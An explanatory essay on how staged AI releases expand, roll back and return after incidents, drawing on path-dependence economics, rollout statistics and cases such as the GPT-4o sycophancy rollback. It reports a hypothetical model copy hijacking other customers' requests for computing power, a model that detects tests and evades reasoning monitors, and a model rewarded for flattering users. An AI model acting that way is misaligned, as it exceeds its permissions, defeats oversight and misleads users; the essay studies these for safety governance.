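# Rollback and path dependence in staged AI deployment after incidents

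## What it means for a deployment decision to depend on its history

AI companies usually release their systems in stages. A new model goes to a small group of testers, then to some customers, and then to everyone, and at each step somebody decides whether to go further. After something goes wrong, companies, and sometimes governments, restrict a system or switch it off, and they may restore it later.

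A system restored after an incident may operate under different conditions than before. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began restoring the previous version three days after the rollout finished, a process that took about 24 hours. In June 2026 its competitor Anthropic suspended the model Claude Fable 5 for all users after the US government placed export controls on it. The model returned on 1 July (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026), but with a stricter safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)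 that the new classifier flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

### Scope, and the steps that change it

Deployment scope covers who may use an AI system, for what, where, in what volume, and with which tools and permissions. Permissions matter most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. For example, an agent may be allowed only to draft an email, or also to send it without being asked. Each dimension of scope can change separately. When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it reopened access through its own products to users worldwide at once, but postponed access through outside cloud services. For the first week, it also limited subscribers on most plans to using half of their weekly allowance on the model. Whether scope has returned must therefore be judged separately for each dimension, since a model can be available to every user again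 and still do less for each of them.

An incident is harm from a system already in use, or behaviour that could have led to harm. A rollback is a return to an earlier model version, as with GPT-4o, or to a narrower scope, as when a company takes away an agent's permission to send email. A pause stops use or training with the intention of resuming. Reinstatement restores some or all of the scope that a company or government withdrew. A system normally has to pass a gate, meaning a test or an approval, before its scope grows or returns. The evidence bar is the amount and kind of evidence needed to pass the gate.

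### Path dependence and hysteresis

A deployment decision is path-dependent when the present scope depends on the order of past events as well as on present evidence and conditions. Pollock (2008), in *Path-Dependent vs. Ergodic Systems*, illustrates the difference with a metal arm. The arm swings to the same position wherever it starts if it hangs from a pin, but stays where somebody put it if it lies on a perfectly flat surface.

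Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, gives a stricter definition of a term that he complains has become a fashionable way to say that history matters. He writes the history up to time t as h(t) and the next outcome as x(t+1) = G(h(t)), where the function G may itself change over time, and classifies processes by how much of the history G depends on. If the set of past events matters but their order does not, he calls the process "phat-dependent", an anagram of "path". If the order can matter as well, the process is path-dependent. If a fixed, finite list of states captures everything relevant about the past, it is state-dependent, the mildest of the three. Suppose a system has had one incident and one clean audit. A rule that counts incidents and audits gives the system the same scope whichever came first, but a rule that restricts the system after any incident until the next clean audit leaves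 it restricted only if the incident came second.

Hysteresis is the form of path dependence in which scope grows at one threshold and shrinks at another, so that between them history decides. Take a company that estimates risk on some agreed scale. It widens scope when the estimate falls below 1, narrows scope when the estimate rises above 3, and changes nothing in between. Two identical systems go through the same three readings in a different order:

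| Reading | Risk, system A | Scope, system A | Risk, system B | Scope, system B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | narrow | 0.5 | wide |
| 2 | 0.5 | wide | 4 | narrow |
| 3 | 2 | wide | 2 | narrow |

Both systems end at risk 2, but A has wide scope and B has narrow scope. B's risk must fall below 1 before its scope widens, while A's risk can rise to 3 without its scope narrowing. With a single threshold, say at 2.5, both would end with wide scope.

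To apply this rule, the only history the company needs is whether scope is now wide or narrow. In Page's terms that is close to state dependence, and it limits how long history can matter. He restates a theorem that early events do not affect the long-run pattern if the number of states is finite, the rule for moving between them stays the same, and every state remains reachable from every other. Under a two-threshold rule, past events can therefore determine a system's scope for months, but not permanently, provided that the risk estimate keeps crossing both thresholds from time to time. More lasting dependence requires something else, such as an incident that changes the rule itself or a state that cannot be returned to.

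Keeping two thresholds need not be a mistake. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a firm that pays a cost each time it enters or leaves a market where the price moves at random. The firm enters only at a price above its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leaves only at a price below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. With invented figures of 100 for the running cost, 200 to enter, 40 to leave and interest of 5 per cent, the entry trigger lies above 110 and the exit trigger below 98. Between the two, the firm keeps doing whatever it was already doing. Dixit found significant hysteresis even with small sunk costs (costs that the firm cannot recover), and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the band between the triggers tends to widen as those costs grow. Switching a widely used AI system off and on again also has costs of this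 kind, such as rewriting the software that relies on it, so we should expect some hysteresis even from careful companies.

### Late return and no return

Slow adjustment can look like hysteresis for a while. When adjustment is slow, scope returns to the level that present evidence supports, but late, because engineers have to test a fix or partners have to reconnect their services. Under hysteresis, a system at risk 2 with narrow scope stays narrow for as long as the risk stays at 2. In principle, one could distinguish the two by holding conditions steady and waiting. The two-threshold unit, which mathematicians call a hysteron, is rate-independent, meaning its response depends on which levels the input has crossed and not on how fast it crossed them. *A rate dependent probabilistic model of hysteresis* (2024) describes the unit this way but questions whether such rigid thresholds give a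 realistic picture of an economic agent. Real companies probably show a mixture of both effects. For example, a company might need three weeks to retest a fix and also want better results than it wanted the first time.

Irreversibility means that scope cannot return at all, and it can apply in either direction. A developer cannot recall copies of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, after publishing them, or roll back to an old model after deleting every copy. Path dependence is weaker. Antonelli (1997), in *The economics of path-dependence in industrial organization*, defines it through small events with long-lasting consequences that later action can still modify to a limited extent, and treats irreversibility as one of its ingredients. Page warns that irreversibility is hard to prove, because one has to show that no sequence of steps leads back, and a long absence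 does not show this.

### History as evidence and history as constraint

Any careful decision-maker would take a past incident into account when it is evidence about the system. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model has a certain serious flaw at 10 per cent, and considers that low enough for wide release. In a given month, a flawed model would cause an incident with probability 0.5 and a sound one with probability 0.05. If an incident occurs, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the flaw to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05), about 53 per cent, and the company narrows the release. It then runs a separate test, which a flawed model would pass one time in twenty and a sound model nineteen times in twenty. The model passes, which lowers the probability to about 5.5 per cent. On this evidence, the model is a better candidate for wide release than it was before the incident. If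 the company still keeps the release narrow, something other than the estimated chance of that flaw explains the decision.

History can constrain a deployment decision when the incident, or the deployment before it, has changed the costs, rules, skills or expectations surrounding that decision. Customers may have moved their work to a rival and would have to pay to move it back. A regulator may have added an approval requirement. An organisation may also have lost the staff who could do the work without the AI system, which makes withdrawal harder. A sensible decision-maker takes these changes into account, so a constrained decision can still be rational. But none of them makes the system itself safer or more dangerous.

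A thought experiment helps to separate the effects of information and constraint. Suppose the developer had learned the same facts about the system from a private laboratory test, with no users, officials or journalists involved. If it would then have chosen a different scope, the difference comes from constraint. Nobody can run this comparison exactly, but it guards against a problem that Page points out in his own scheme, where any process becomes state-dependent if the whole history counts as the state. Similarly, if every cost and rule that an incident left behind counts as a "present condition", no deployment decision ever depends on its history.

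Requiring stronger evidence before redeployment is difficult to classify as path dependence, because an incident is also evidence about the checks the system passed before release. OpenAI launched the faulty GPT-4o update after good results from its evaluations and a trial with a small number of users, but it had no pre-release evaluation for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. A careful developer would add one after such an incident. The stricter Fable 5 classifier is a harder case. Anthropic maintains that the reported method of bypassing its safeguards exposed none of the model's unique capabilities. If so, the classifier looks more like a condition of redeployment than a response to new danger, but Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation.

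### Where the ideas come from

The economic historian Paul David popularized the idea of path dependence with the history of the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, describes how the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of an early typewriter so that its typebars would jam less often. Later designs solved the jamming in other ways, and at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. David attributes this to touch typing, which required typists to train on a particular layout. Each additional QWERTY typist made QWERTY machines more useful to employers, and each additional QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more useful to typists. Retraining typists was expensive and changing a machine's keyboard was cheap, so manufacturers adopted the layout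 that typists already knew.

Researchers still disagree about whether QWERTY was a bad outcome. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their circumstances. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, had already argued in reply to earlier critics that path-dependent processes differ widely in how predictable they are and in whether they lock in. An outcome can depend on history and still be good, and so can a decision to keep an AI system restricted.

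*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents a mathematical model of path dependence. Two types of buyer arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. A buyer of type R gets a + r·n(A) from technology A and b + r·n(B) from technology B, where n counts earlier adopters and a is larger than b. This buyer prefers A at first, but switches to B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (a − b)/r. If a − b is 10 and r is 1, a lead of 11 is enough. The other type already prefers B, so from then on everyone chooses B and its lead keeps growing. If returns instead diminish with adoption, a lead makes a technology less attractive, and the effects of early chance events average out. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes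 that the economy can lock in to an inefficient technology, and that standard taxes or subsidies do not easily shift it.

Page proves that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for the long-run outcome to depend on history, so a product that gains from having more users is not necessarily path-dependent. He also argues that almost any constraint, including a budget, can make the outcome depend on history. A new approval rule could therefore make deployment path-dependent even for a system that hardly anyone uses.

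In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, framed the problem as one of control. In his formulation, which Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, society can still control a technology early on but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and by the time the harms are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Collingridge called the later condition entrenchment. He recommended keeping alternatives open and preferring decisions with a low control cost, meaning the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be mistaken. Staged rollout follows the same logic, since it gathers information while scope is still small and easy to cut. This approach is limited because some effects become evident only once people have deployed a technology, scaled it up and embedded it in social and economic life, as *Social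 Control of Technological Risks*, a later restatement of the dilemma, makes clear.

### Two opposite hypotheses

These ideas suggest two hypothetical patterns in AI deployment. To compare them, suppose a decision-maker with the same evidence but no history would use a single risk threshold of 2.

Under the pattern "fast out, slow back", the company cuts scope at about 2 but restores it only below 1. The incident makes the company more cautious because it leaves behind suspicion, new rules or a higher standard of evidence. The hypothesis is wrong if systems, once fixed, regularly return on the same evidence that sufficed for their first release. It is also doubtful if the higher standard is only a justified correction of release requirements that were too weak.

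Under the pattern "easy in, hard to withdraw", the company widens scope at an estimated risk of about 2 but cuts it only above 3. Users, revenue and rivals have come to depend on the wider scope, which makes the company more likely to keep it. This hypothesis fails if companies cut a system with millions of users as readily as one with a few thousand, given the same estimated risk. A company that hesitates to withdraw a popular system may be protecting its revenue, or it may be correctly treating a long record of use without harm as evidence of safety. A test of the hypothesis needs to rule out the second explanation.

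A single system can follow both patterns. For instance, its maker might quickly withdraw an agent's permission to act without being asked but leave the underlying chatbot open to everyone.

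## How a staged rollout decides when to expand

A company can widen a release by giving the new version to a growing share of its users, for example 1 per cent, then 10, 50 and 100 per cent. It can also open the system to one group after another, for example its own staff, then trusted partners, paying customers and finally everyone.

Releasing an update to a growing share of users is routine for ordinary software. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) mentions that Apple's App Store can spread an update over seven days on a fixed schedule, and that Google's Play Console gives developers more choice over the timing. Software normally picks the users at random, so the first 1 per cent should resemble the rest, and engineers can run an A/B test that compares them with a random control group still on the old version.

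Releasing by tier works differently because the company chooses who gets access first. Trusted partners may be good at finding flaws and unlikely to abuse the system, but for the same reasons their experience is a poor guide to how the general public will use it.

When a release goes to a random share of users, engineers can write the decision to expand as a formula. The two papers below describe general statistical methods for apps and websites, and neither deals with AI models. They are useful here because the methods specify how much harm a company accepts from a release, and with what probability.

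### Uber's loss limit

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a method from the ride-hailing company Uber. In its example, engineers release a feature to 1, 5, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of the target users over five days. Until the last stage, a control group of the same size keeps the old version. Two separate calculations run during the release.

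One calculation looks for damage. It compares the two groups on measures such as the share of sessions that end in an order or in a crash. The system repeats the comparison every hour, and an ordinary statistical test with a 5 per cent error rate would produce many false alarms over 168 checks in a week. The team therefore uses a sequential test, whose wider confidence interval stays valid however often somebody looks:

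(x̄₁ − x̄₀) ± √[ (V(V + τ)/τ) × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ]

Here x̄₁ and x̄₀ are the averages with and without the feature, V is the variance of the difference between them, α is the error rate, and τ describes how large a difference the engineers consider plausible in advance. If the interval lies entirely on the harmful side of zero, the system alerts the developers, and they or the system can switch the feature off for everyone.

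The other calculation sets the size of the next stage. The absence of an alarm does not show that a feature is sound, because the sample may still be too small. The simplest schedule moves up after a fixed time without an alarm. A second one aims for enough users to detect a degradation of a chosen size. The third, which the paper calls risk-based, has four steps:

1. The engineers choose a tolerable loss C, say 100 lost orders, and a probability R of exceeding it, say 10 per cent.
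2. They use the data so far, D, to estimate the feature's effect δ on orders per user. The estimate is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s.
3. They require that Pr(N·δ ≤ −C | D) ≤ R, where N is the total number of users who will have had the feature by the end of the next stage.
4. They solve for the largest permitted total, N = −C / (m + s·Φ⁻¹(R)), and subtract the users who already have the feature. Φ⁻¹(R) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability R, which is −1.28 for 10 per cent.

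In an invented example, 2,000 users have had the feature, and its estimated effect is zero orders per user, with a standard deviation of 0.01. N is then 100/0.0128, or about 7,800, so the next stage may add 5,800 users. Suppose the standard deviation has halved after that stage. If the estimate is still zero, another 7,800 users may join. But if the estimate has dropped to −0.01, N is only about 6,100, which is fewer than the 7,800 users already exposed, so the formula allows no new ones.

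Even then, conditions added by Zhao and colleagues keep the share from falling, except to zero, and cap it at 50 per cent in this part of the rollout. The next share is min(max(p, n/M), 0.5), where p is the present share, n is the size from step 4 and M is the predicted number of users in the next stage. The final move to 100 per cent depends on whether the test has had enough users to detect a degradation of the chosen size.

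The rollout is therefore designed to expand and contract differently. A feature's share rises in several steps under the loss limit but falls in one step, after a different test. If the estimate is bad enough to stop the expansion but not to raise an alarm, the share stays where it is. A feature that reached 20 per cent before its results worsened stays at 20, while one that reached only 5 per cent stays at 5, even if their estimates are now the same. This dependence on the earlier share is a small-scale form of hysteresis, and it lasts only until further data permit growth or trigger the alarm.

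The paper counts any code change as a new feature, so a repaired version would presumably start again at 1 per cent. Re-releasing it would take longer than the rollback did, but the standard of evidence would be the same as for its first release.

The team tested the schedules in 200 trials each, with a harmless feature and with an artificially damaged one. On data from a real Uber rollout, the risk-based schedule detected the damage after 44 hours on average and fully released the harmless feature after 52. The slower of two fixed schedules took 58 and 67 hours. Losses from the damaged feature exceeded the limit in 12 per cent of the risk-based trials on real data and about 10 per cent on simulated data, against a target of 10. With so few trials, the gap between 10 and 12 per cent could easily be chance. On the real data, the faster fixed schedule exceeded the limit in 22 per cent of trials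 and the slower one in 12 per cent, so the risk-based schedule's advantage over the slower one was speed.

### A release as a budget

Li and colleagues treat a whole release as spending from one fixed budget of harm. The result of a stage is the difference that the new version made, added up over everyone who received it:

r = Σ [Y(1) − Y(0)]

Y(1) is a user's outcome with the new version, and Y(0) is the outcome the same user would have had without it. Nobody can observe both, so the algorithm estimates the missing one from the control group. R is the running total of the differences, Y(1) − Y(0), so harm makes it negative. The company sets a budget B and a tolerance δ, and requires that Pr(R > B) ≥ 1 − δ when the release ends. If B is −500 and δ is 5 per cent, there must be at least a 95 per cent chance that R ends above −500.

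To control this probability over the whole release, the algorithm gives each stage t its own tolerance Δₜ, chosen so that the product of all the terms (1 − Δₜ) is at least 1 − δ. With ten equal stages and a total of 5 per cent, each stage gets 1 − 0.95^(1/10), or about 0.51 per cent. Before a stage begins, the algorithm finds the largest number of users m for which

(b − E[R]) / SD[R] ≤ Φ⁻¹(Δₜ)

where b is the part of the budget available so far, and E[R] and SD[R] are the expected value and standard deviation of the running total if m more users receive the new version. For a tolerance of 0.51 per cent, the right-hand side is −2.57, so the expected total must stay at least 2.57 standard deviations above the limit. The condition reduces to a quadratic equation in m, which a computer solves directly. The algorithm never gives the new version to more than half of the users in a stage, and if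 no positive m satisfies the condition, nobody new receives it.

Unlike Uber's method, this one lets the share of users fall as well as rise, so a bad stage can shrink the next one without ending the release. Past stages still affect later ones because their outcomes inform the estimate of the effect and their losses use up the budget. If a faulty version uses up 400 of the 500 units before engineers repair it, the repaired version has only 100 left, even though the earlier losses are weak evidence of how it will perform. In the simulations, a feature that starts out harmful and becomes beneficial might never reach half of the users if the budget was small and the tolerance low. Holding back part of the budget in the early stages led to faster expansion later.

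Li and colleagues also simulated 5,000 releases of ten stages with 500 users each. About 1.2 per cent exhausted the budget, against the permitted 5 per cent, and the result held for several kinds of outcome data that violate the model's assumptions. The control failed when the new version became worse at every stage, because the algorithm predicts the next stage from earlier ones. The team then applied the method to a six-stage release at LinkedIn, with simulated data for individual users. LinkedIn's data scientists had chosen their schedule without an explicit budget, but it roughly matched one that the algorithm produces when it holds budget back. The team suggests from this match that one could infer a company's implied budget and risk tolerance from its past schedule, though one release is weak evidence for that.

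### The limit of small stages

Both methods suit harm that is fairly common and quick to measure, such as lost orders. The most serious failures of an AI system may be much rarer. If each user independently has the same chance p of a serious failure, the probability of seeing none among n users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

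p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 users without a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a release to 10 million people would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But even a rate of 1 in 100,000 would cause about 100 failures among 10 million users, and there would be a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures among the first 10,000.

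If the company adds an intermediate stage, expanding from 10,000 users to 100,000 instead of 10 million, the same bound allows only about 30 failures before the next decision. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million users without a failure.

A single failure among the first 10,000 users raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3 to about 4.7 in 10,000, which is a modest change statistically. A company that withdraws a system after one incident is probably responding to something else, such as the severity of the harm, an investigation that found a repeatable cause, or public pressure.

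A first stage that lasts a few days cannot reveal harm that takes months to build up, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, however many users it includes. A company can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in the user trial that gave encouraging results before its GPT-4o update.

The risk from attackers is also hard to measure in an early stage, because a random 1 per cent of users contains only about 1 per cent of the people who would try to misuse a system, and a tier of vetted partners is meant to contain none. Attacks are also not independent events. One person who finds a way around the safeguards can publish it, causing the failure rate to jump after the stage is over. Finally, some effects appear only at scale. Li and colleagues assume that one user's outcome does not depend on who else has the new version. That assumption fails if, for example, thousands of AI agents act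 on the same market or exploit the same software flaw.

### Access tiers at frontier laboratories

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages as early as 2019. The model could write several coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) recounts that OpenAI withheld the full model and its source code because it feared misuse, and gave selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration. It later released a partial version, and the full one months after that. Many academic researchers thought the company had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Because OpenAI was publishing the model itself, it could delay each release but not reverse it.

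The main concern in September 2026 was hacking. OpenAI had judged that its new model GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. It had paused some internal work on the model in August to add stricter safeguards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that business users in Daybreak, a programme for approved testers, received Astra first. OpenAI planned a version with additional cybersecurity guardrails for paying ChatGPT users. Safeguards in both versions block the most advanced hacking capabilities.

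According to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, Daybreak's Blue tier offers general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches. The Red tier adds models OpenAI trained specifically for security research, including one that refuses fewer high-risk requests. On 5 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another specialist model, which organisations can apply to use through Daybreak. OpenAI trained it to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

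Google followed a similar order with Gemini 4 Argon. On 2 September, it had launched its own limited-access programme, Fairwind, for governments and trusted partners (Flynn, 2026, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*). When Google presented Argon on 30 September, it gave the model first to vetted cybersecurity experts and set no date for a public release. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google intended to use their feedback to strengthen the safeguards before expanding access. Google had already said that customers of its paid API and subscribers to its 200-dollar monthly plan would get access next (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*).

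The wider release came thirteen days later, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. In practice, this covered developers and companies on paid access and subscribers to two Google plans, while free users still had to wait (Digital Trends, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*). Google also planned to admit hundreds more partners to Fairwind (The News, *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*). Fairwind partners continue to receive a version with looser restrictions on cybersecurity tasks (Finance.ua, *Google відкрила глобальний доступ до ШІ-моделі Gemini 4 Argon*).

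As these tiers widen access from defenders to the public, the number of users grows, but the public version does less. A good record among defenders is therefore evidence about a group with different users and partly different permissions from the public release.

The first tier has a purpose besides testing. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes early access as a head start for organisations such as governments, hospitals and telecommunications companies, which can build defences before new threats arrive. Google said that early tests of Argon had uncovered a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide. If defenders had repaired such flaws during the first two weeks, a wider release would have become less dangerous even if Google had learned nothing new about the model.

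Outsiders know less about the evidence that Google required. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes the safeguards Google presented with the wider release, including a monitor that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning, and three layers of real-time protection against attempts to trick the model. In Google's tests, Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in web pages, code or emails in 0.7 per cent of cases. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the newsletter writer thezvi credits Google with publishing a 217-page safety report but often could not tell what its scores meant. Google's shorter model card states that the results of simulated attacks "satisfied required launch thresholds". Without knowing the thresholds, readers cannot judge how close Argon came to failing.

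thezvi also draws two findings from the report that weaken the evidence for the gate. Argon recognises more often than earlier models that it is in a test, so its behaviour in tests may be a less reliable guide to its behaviour in use. And it can often evade monitoring of its written reasoning when it has a motive to, although this hurts its performance on hard tasks. A stage of limited real use could in principle compensate for weak laboratory tests, but thirteen days with trusted users is a short trial for that purpose.

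### The dispute over gradual release

Nolan describes a 2025 post on safety and alignment in which OpenAI argued for iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it and then improving the safety measures. The company favours this approach because it expects AI to improve continuously, not in one sudden leap. If progress is gradual, experience with one model should help make the next one safer, and a company that waits for complete assurance misses evidence that only real use can supply.

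Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubts that the steps are small enough. He told Nolan that the approach works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time, but that OpenAI's next system could differ significantly from its last. The 3/n bound has the same weakness, because millions of safe conversations with one model put a bound on another model's failure rate only if the two fail in similar ways.

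Nolan also points out that the post did not mention staged deployment, in which a company releases one model to successive groups and evaluates it after each. A company could practise iterative deployment and still release every new model to everyone on the first day. The Astra and Argon releases used stages, so on this point practice in 2026 was more cautious than the post required.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, objects that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. He calls OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the company, also wants it to test systems properly in isolation first. Staging reduces the number of users who encounter a new fault, but it protects people who never use the system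 much less, since one attacker in a small first group could harm millions of them. Vetted tiers partly address this objection by keeping likely attackers out, but developers then learn less about how attackers behave.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, supports iterative deployment and praised most of the company's post, but he objects to its account of GPT-2. OpenAI now presents that release as too cautious and attributes the caution to a belief that powerful AI would arrive suddenly. Brundage, who took part in the discussions at the time, says this belief played no role. He says OpenAI released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, as iterative deployment recommends, and that many security experts thanked the company for its caution.

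Brundage's larger worry is the burden of proof. He reads the post as favouring release and treating concerns as alarmist unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The disagreement is over whether the developer has to show that expansion is safe enough or critics have to show that it is not. Both sides have an interest in their version of events, since Brundage helped to shape the GPT-2 release and OpenAI benefits from releasing models quickly. The GPT-2 episode cannot settle the matter, because nobody observed what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full model at once. Even if OpenAI's caution in 2019 was unnecessary, that would be weak evidence about how cautiously to release a model as capable as Astra.

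## How an incident leads to a rollback, and what can be rolled back

Testing misses some faults, which appear only once a system is in wide use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what developers of the most capable AI models could do about such faults. The report, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, adapts the methods that security teams use against computer break-ins.

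They expect danger either from a flaw that testing missed or from a model that becomes more dangerous after release even though its weights stay the same. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. The old limit had made autonomous agents stall a few minutes into each hour. Under the higher limit the agents become practical, and people soon use them for cyberattacks and political manipulation. The company meant only to allow more use, but it also expanded what people could do with the model.

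The plan has four phases. During preparation, the company lists possible threats, chooses triggers, decides who may act and agrees on substitutes with its customers. During monitoring and analysis, it collects data on the model's use and separates real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it restricts the model, informs the authorities and moves important customers to the substitutes. Recovery and follow-up includes repair, review and deciding whether to restore service. For a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for redeployment, ideally with outside auditors involved, but they do not specify what evidence would meet it.

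### From an alert to a decision

In another invented incident, a language model with internet access has been on the market for a week when, at 1 a.m., about 15 per cent of its answers become unrelated to the questions. Other software processes most of these answers automatically, so only about one in ten reaches a person who could mark it as unsatisfactory. Over the next hour, the share of unrelated answers rises to 30 per cent. An automatic trigger, set at 3 per cent of answers marked unsatisfactory, then closes the service to everyone except a short list of essential users.

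A trigger of this kind can lag far behind the fault. If the company counts complaints as a share of all answers, and everyone who sees an unrelated answer complains, the complaint rate is only 1.5 per cent when 15 per cent of answers are wrong, and 3 per cent when 30 per cent are wrong.

The company's security team, which works around the clock, now has to decide whether the alert is a real incident, a false alarm or a "benign positive", such as an attack the company ordered as a test. The team also judges severity, which determines how strong the response should be. In the example, analysts notice that the stray answers all concern biological data, and customers confirm that they sent no such requests. By five o'clock, the team concludes that somebody has hacked the service.

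The head of security and the chief executive are asleep. The team leader consults the response plan, correctly decides that the scale of the problem and its unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown, and orders one without further approval. Later tests trace the hack to one copy of the model itself. A user had asked it to develop an antiviral drug, and it had hijacked other customers' requests to get more computing power.

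The leader could act quickly because the company had already decided who could stop the model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic action where people would be too slow. In 2012, for example, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in under an hour because of a software fault. People also need the power to intervene when no automatic trigger has fired, because nobody can list every possible failure in advance.

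Several parties can each have the authority to stop a system. On Toyota's production line, any worker could halt production by pulling a cord. In the Covid-19 vaccine trials, either the manufacturer or an independent safety board could cause a pause after a participant fell ill. Restarting took more agreement, because the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. When one party can stop a system but several must agree to restart it, its scope is easier to reduce than to restore, even if each party applies the same standard to both decisions.

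### What a company can cut

O'Brien and colleagues group the possible corrections into five kinds, which roughly match the dimensions of deployment scope:

| Restriction on | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block an abusive account, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, or the number of applications that run on the model |
| Capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can take into account, limit its autonomy |
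| Uses | Forbid high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
| Availability as a whole (shutdown) | Withdraw the model from the market, cut the power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

A company can combine these measures and lift them separately. In the first invented case, the company responds to the misuse of agents by restoring the limit on prompts for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. It lifts the limit again several months later, once it has identified the attackers and added other restrictions. Google restricted a single capability in February 2024, when it temporarily stopped Gemini from generating images of people after discovering a problem with the content. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites this as an example of an emergency response. It also recommends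 reviewing incidents without assigning blame, so that the people closest to them report honestly.

Returning to an earlier model is not listed separately among the five kinds. O'Brien and colleagues mention it mainly as a fallback for customers who lose the current model, alongside ordinary software and human staff. An emergency service or energy company may be unable to wait for a repair, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to agree on fallbacks with such customers in advance. They also want contracts to allow for emergency restrictions, because a developer that has guaranteed a minimum availability might otherwise feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model early.

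Some of these ideas have since entered company policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the chipmaker NVIDIA 75 per cent for its incident procedures, which include returning to a previous model version, ending a model's availability and holding regular safety drills. The score covers only written procedures, so it is weak evidence of how NVIDIA would perform in an emergency. Nearly three years after O'Brien and colleagues wrote, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing incident response models still do not fit the risks of the most capable AI. It calls for exercises, tools that return a system to a saved version known to be safe, and standard response plans tested in operation.

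### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described most of the events that led it to roll back an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

In one change, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. A reward signal is a score given to a model's answers during reinforcement learning, in which the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers of the kind that score well. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

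Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against good results from prepared test questions and the A/B test, and launched the model. It later called this "the wrong call". The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that had learned to please raters would tend to score well.

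OpenAI watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives along with the user's messages. This quickly reduced much of the harm without replacing the model. On Monday 28 April they began a 24-hour rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about as long as the release, and less time than OpenAI had needed to recognise the problem.

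O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the spread of harm, from remediation, which removes its cause. The new system prompt and the rollback mainly contained the fault. Remediation required changes to training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it was still testing fixes after restoring the old version, and admits it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

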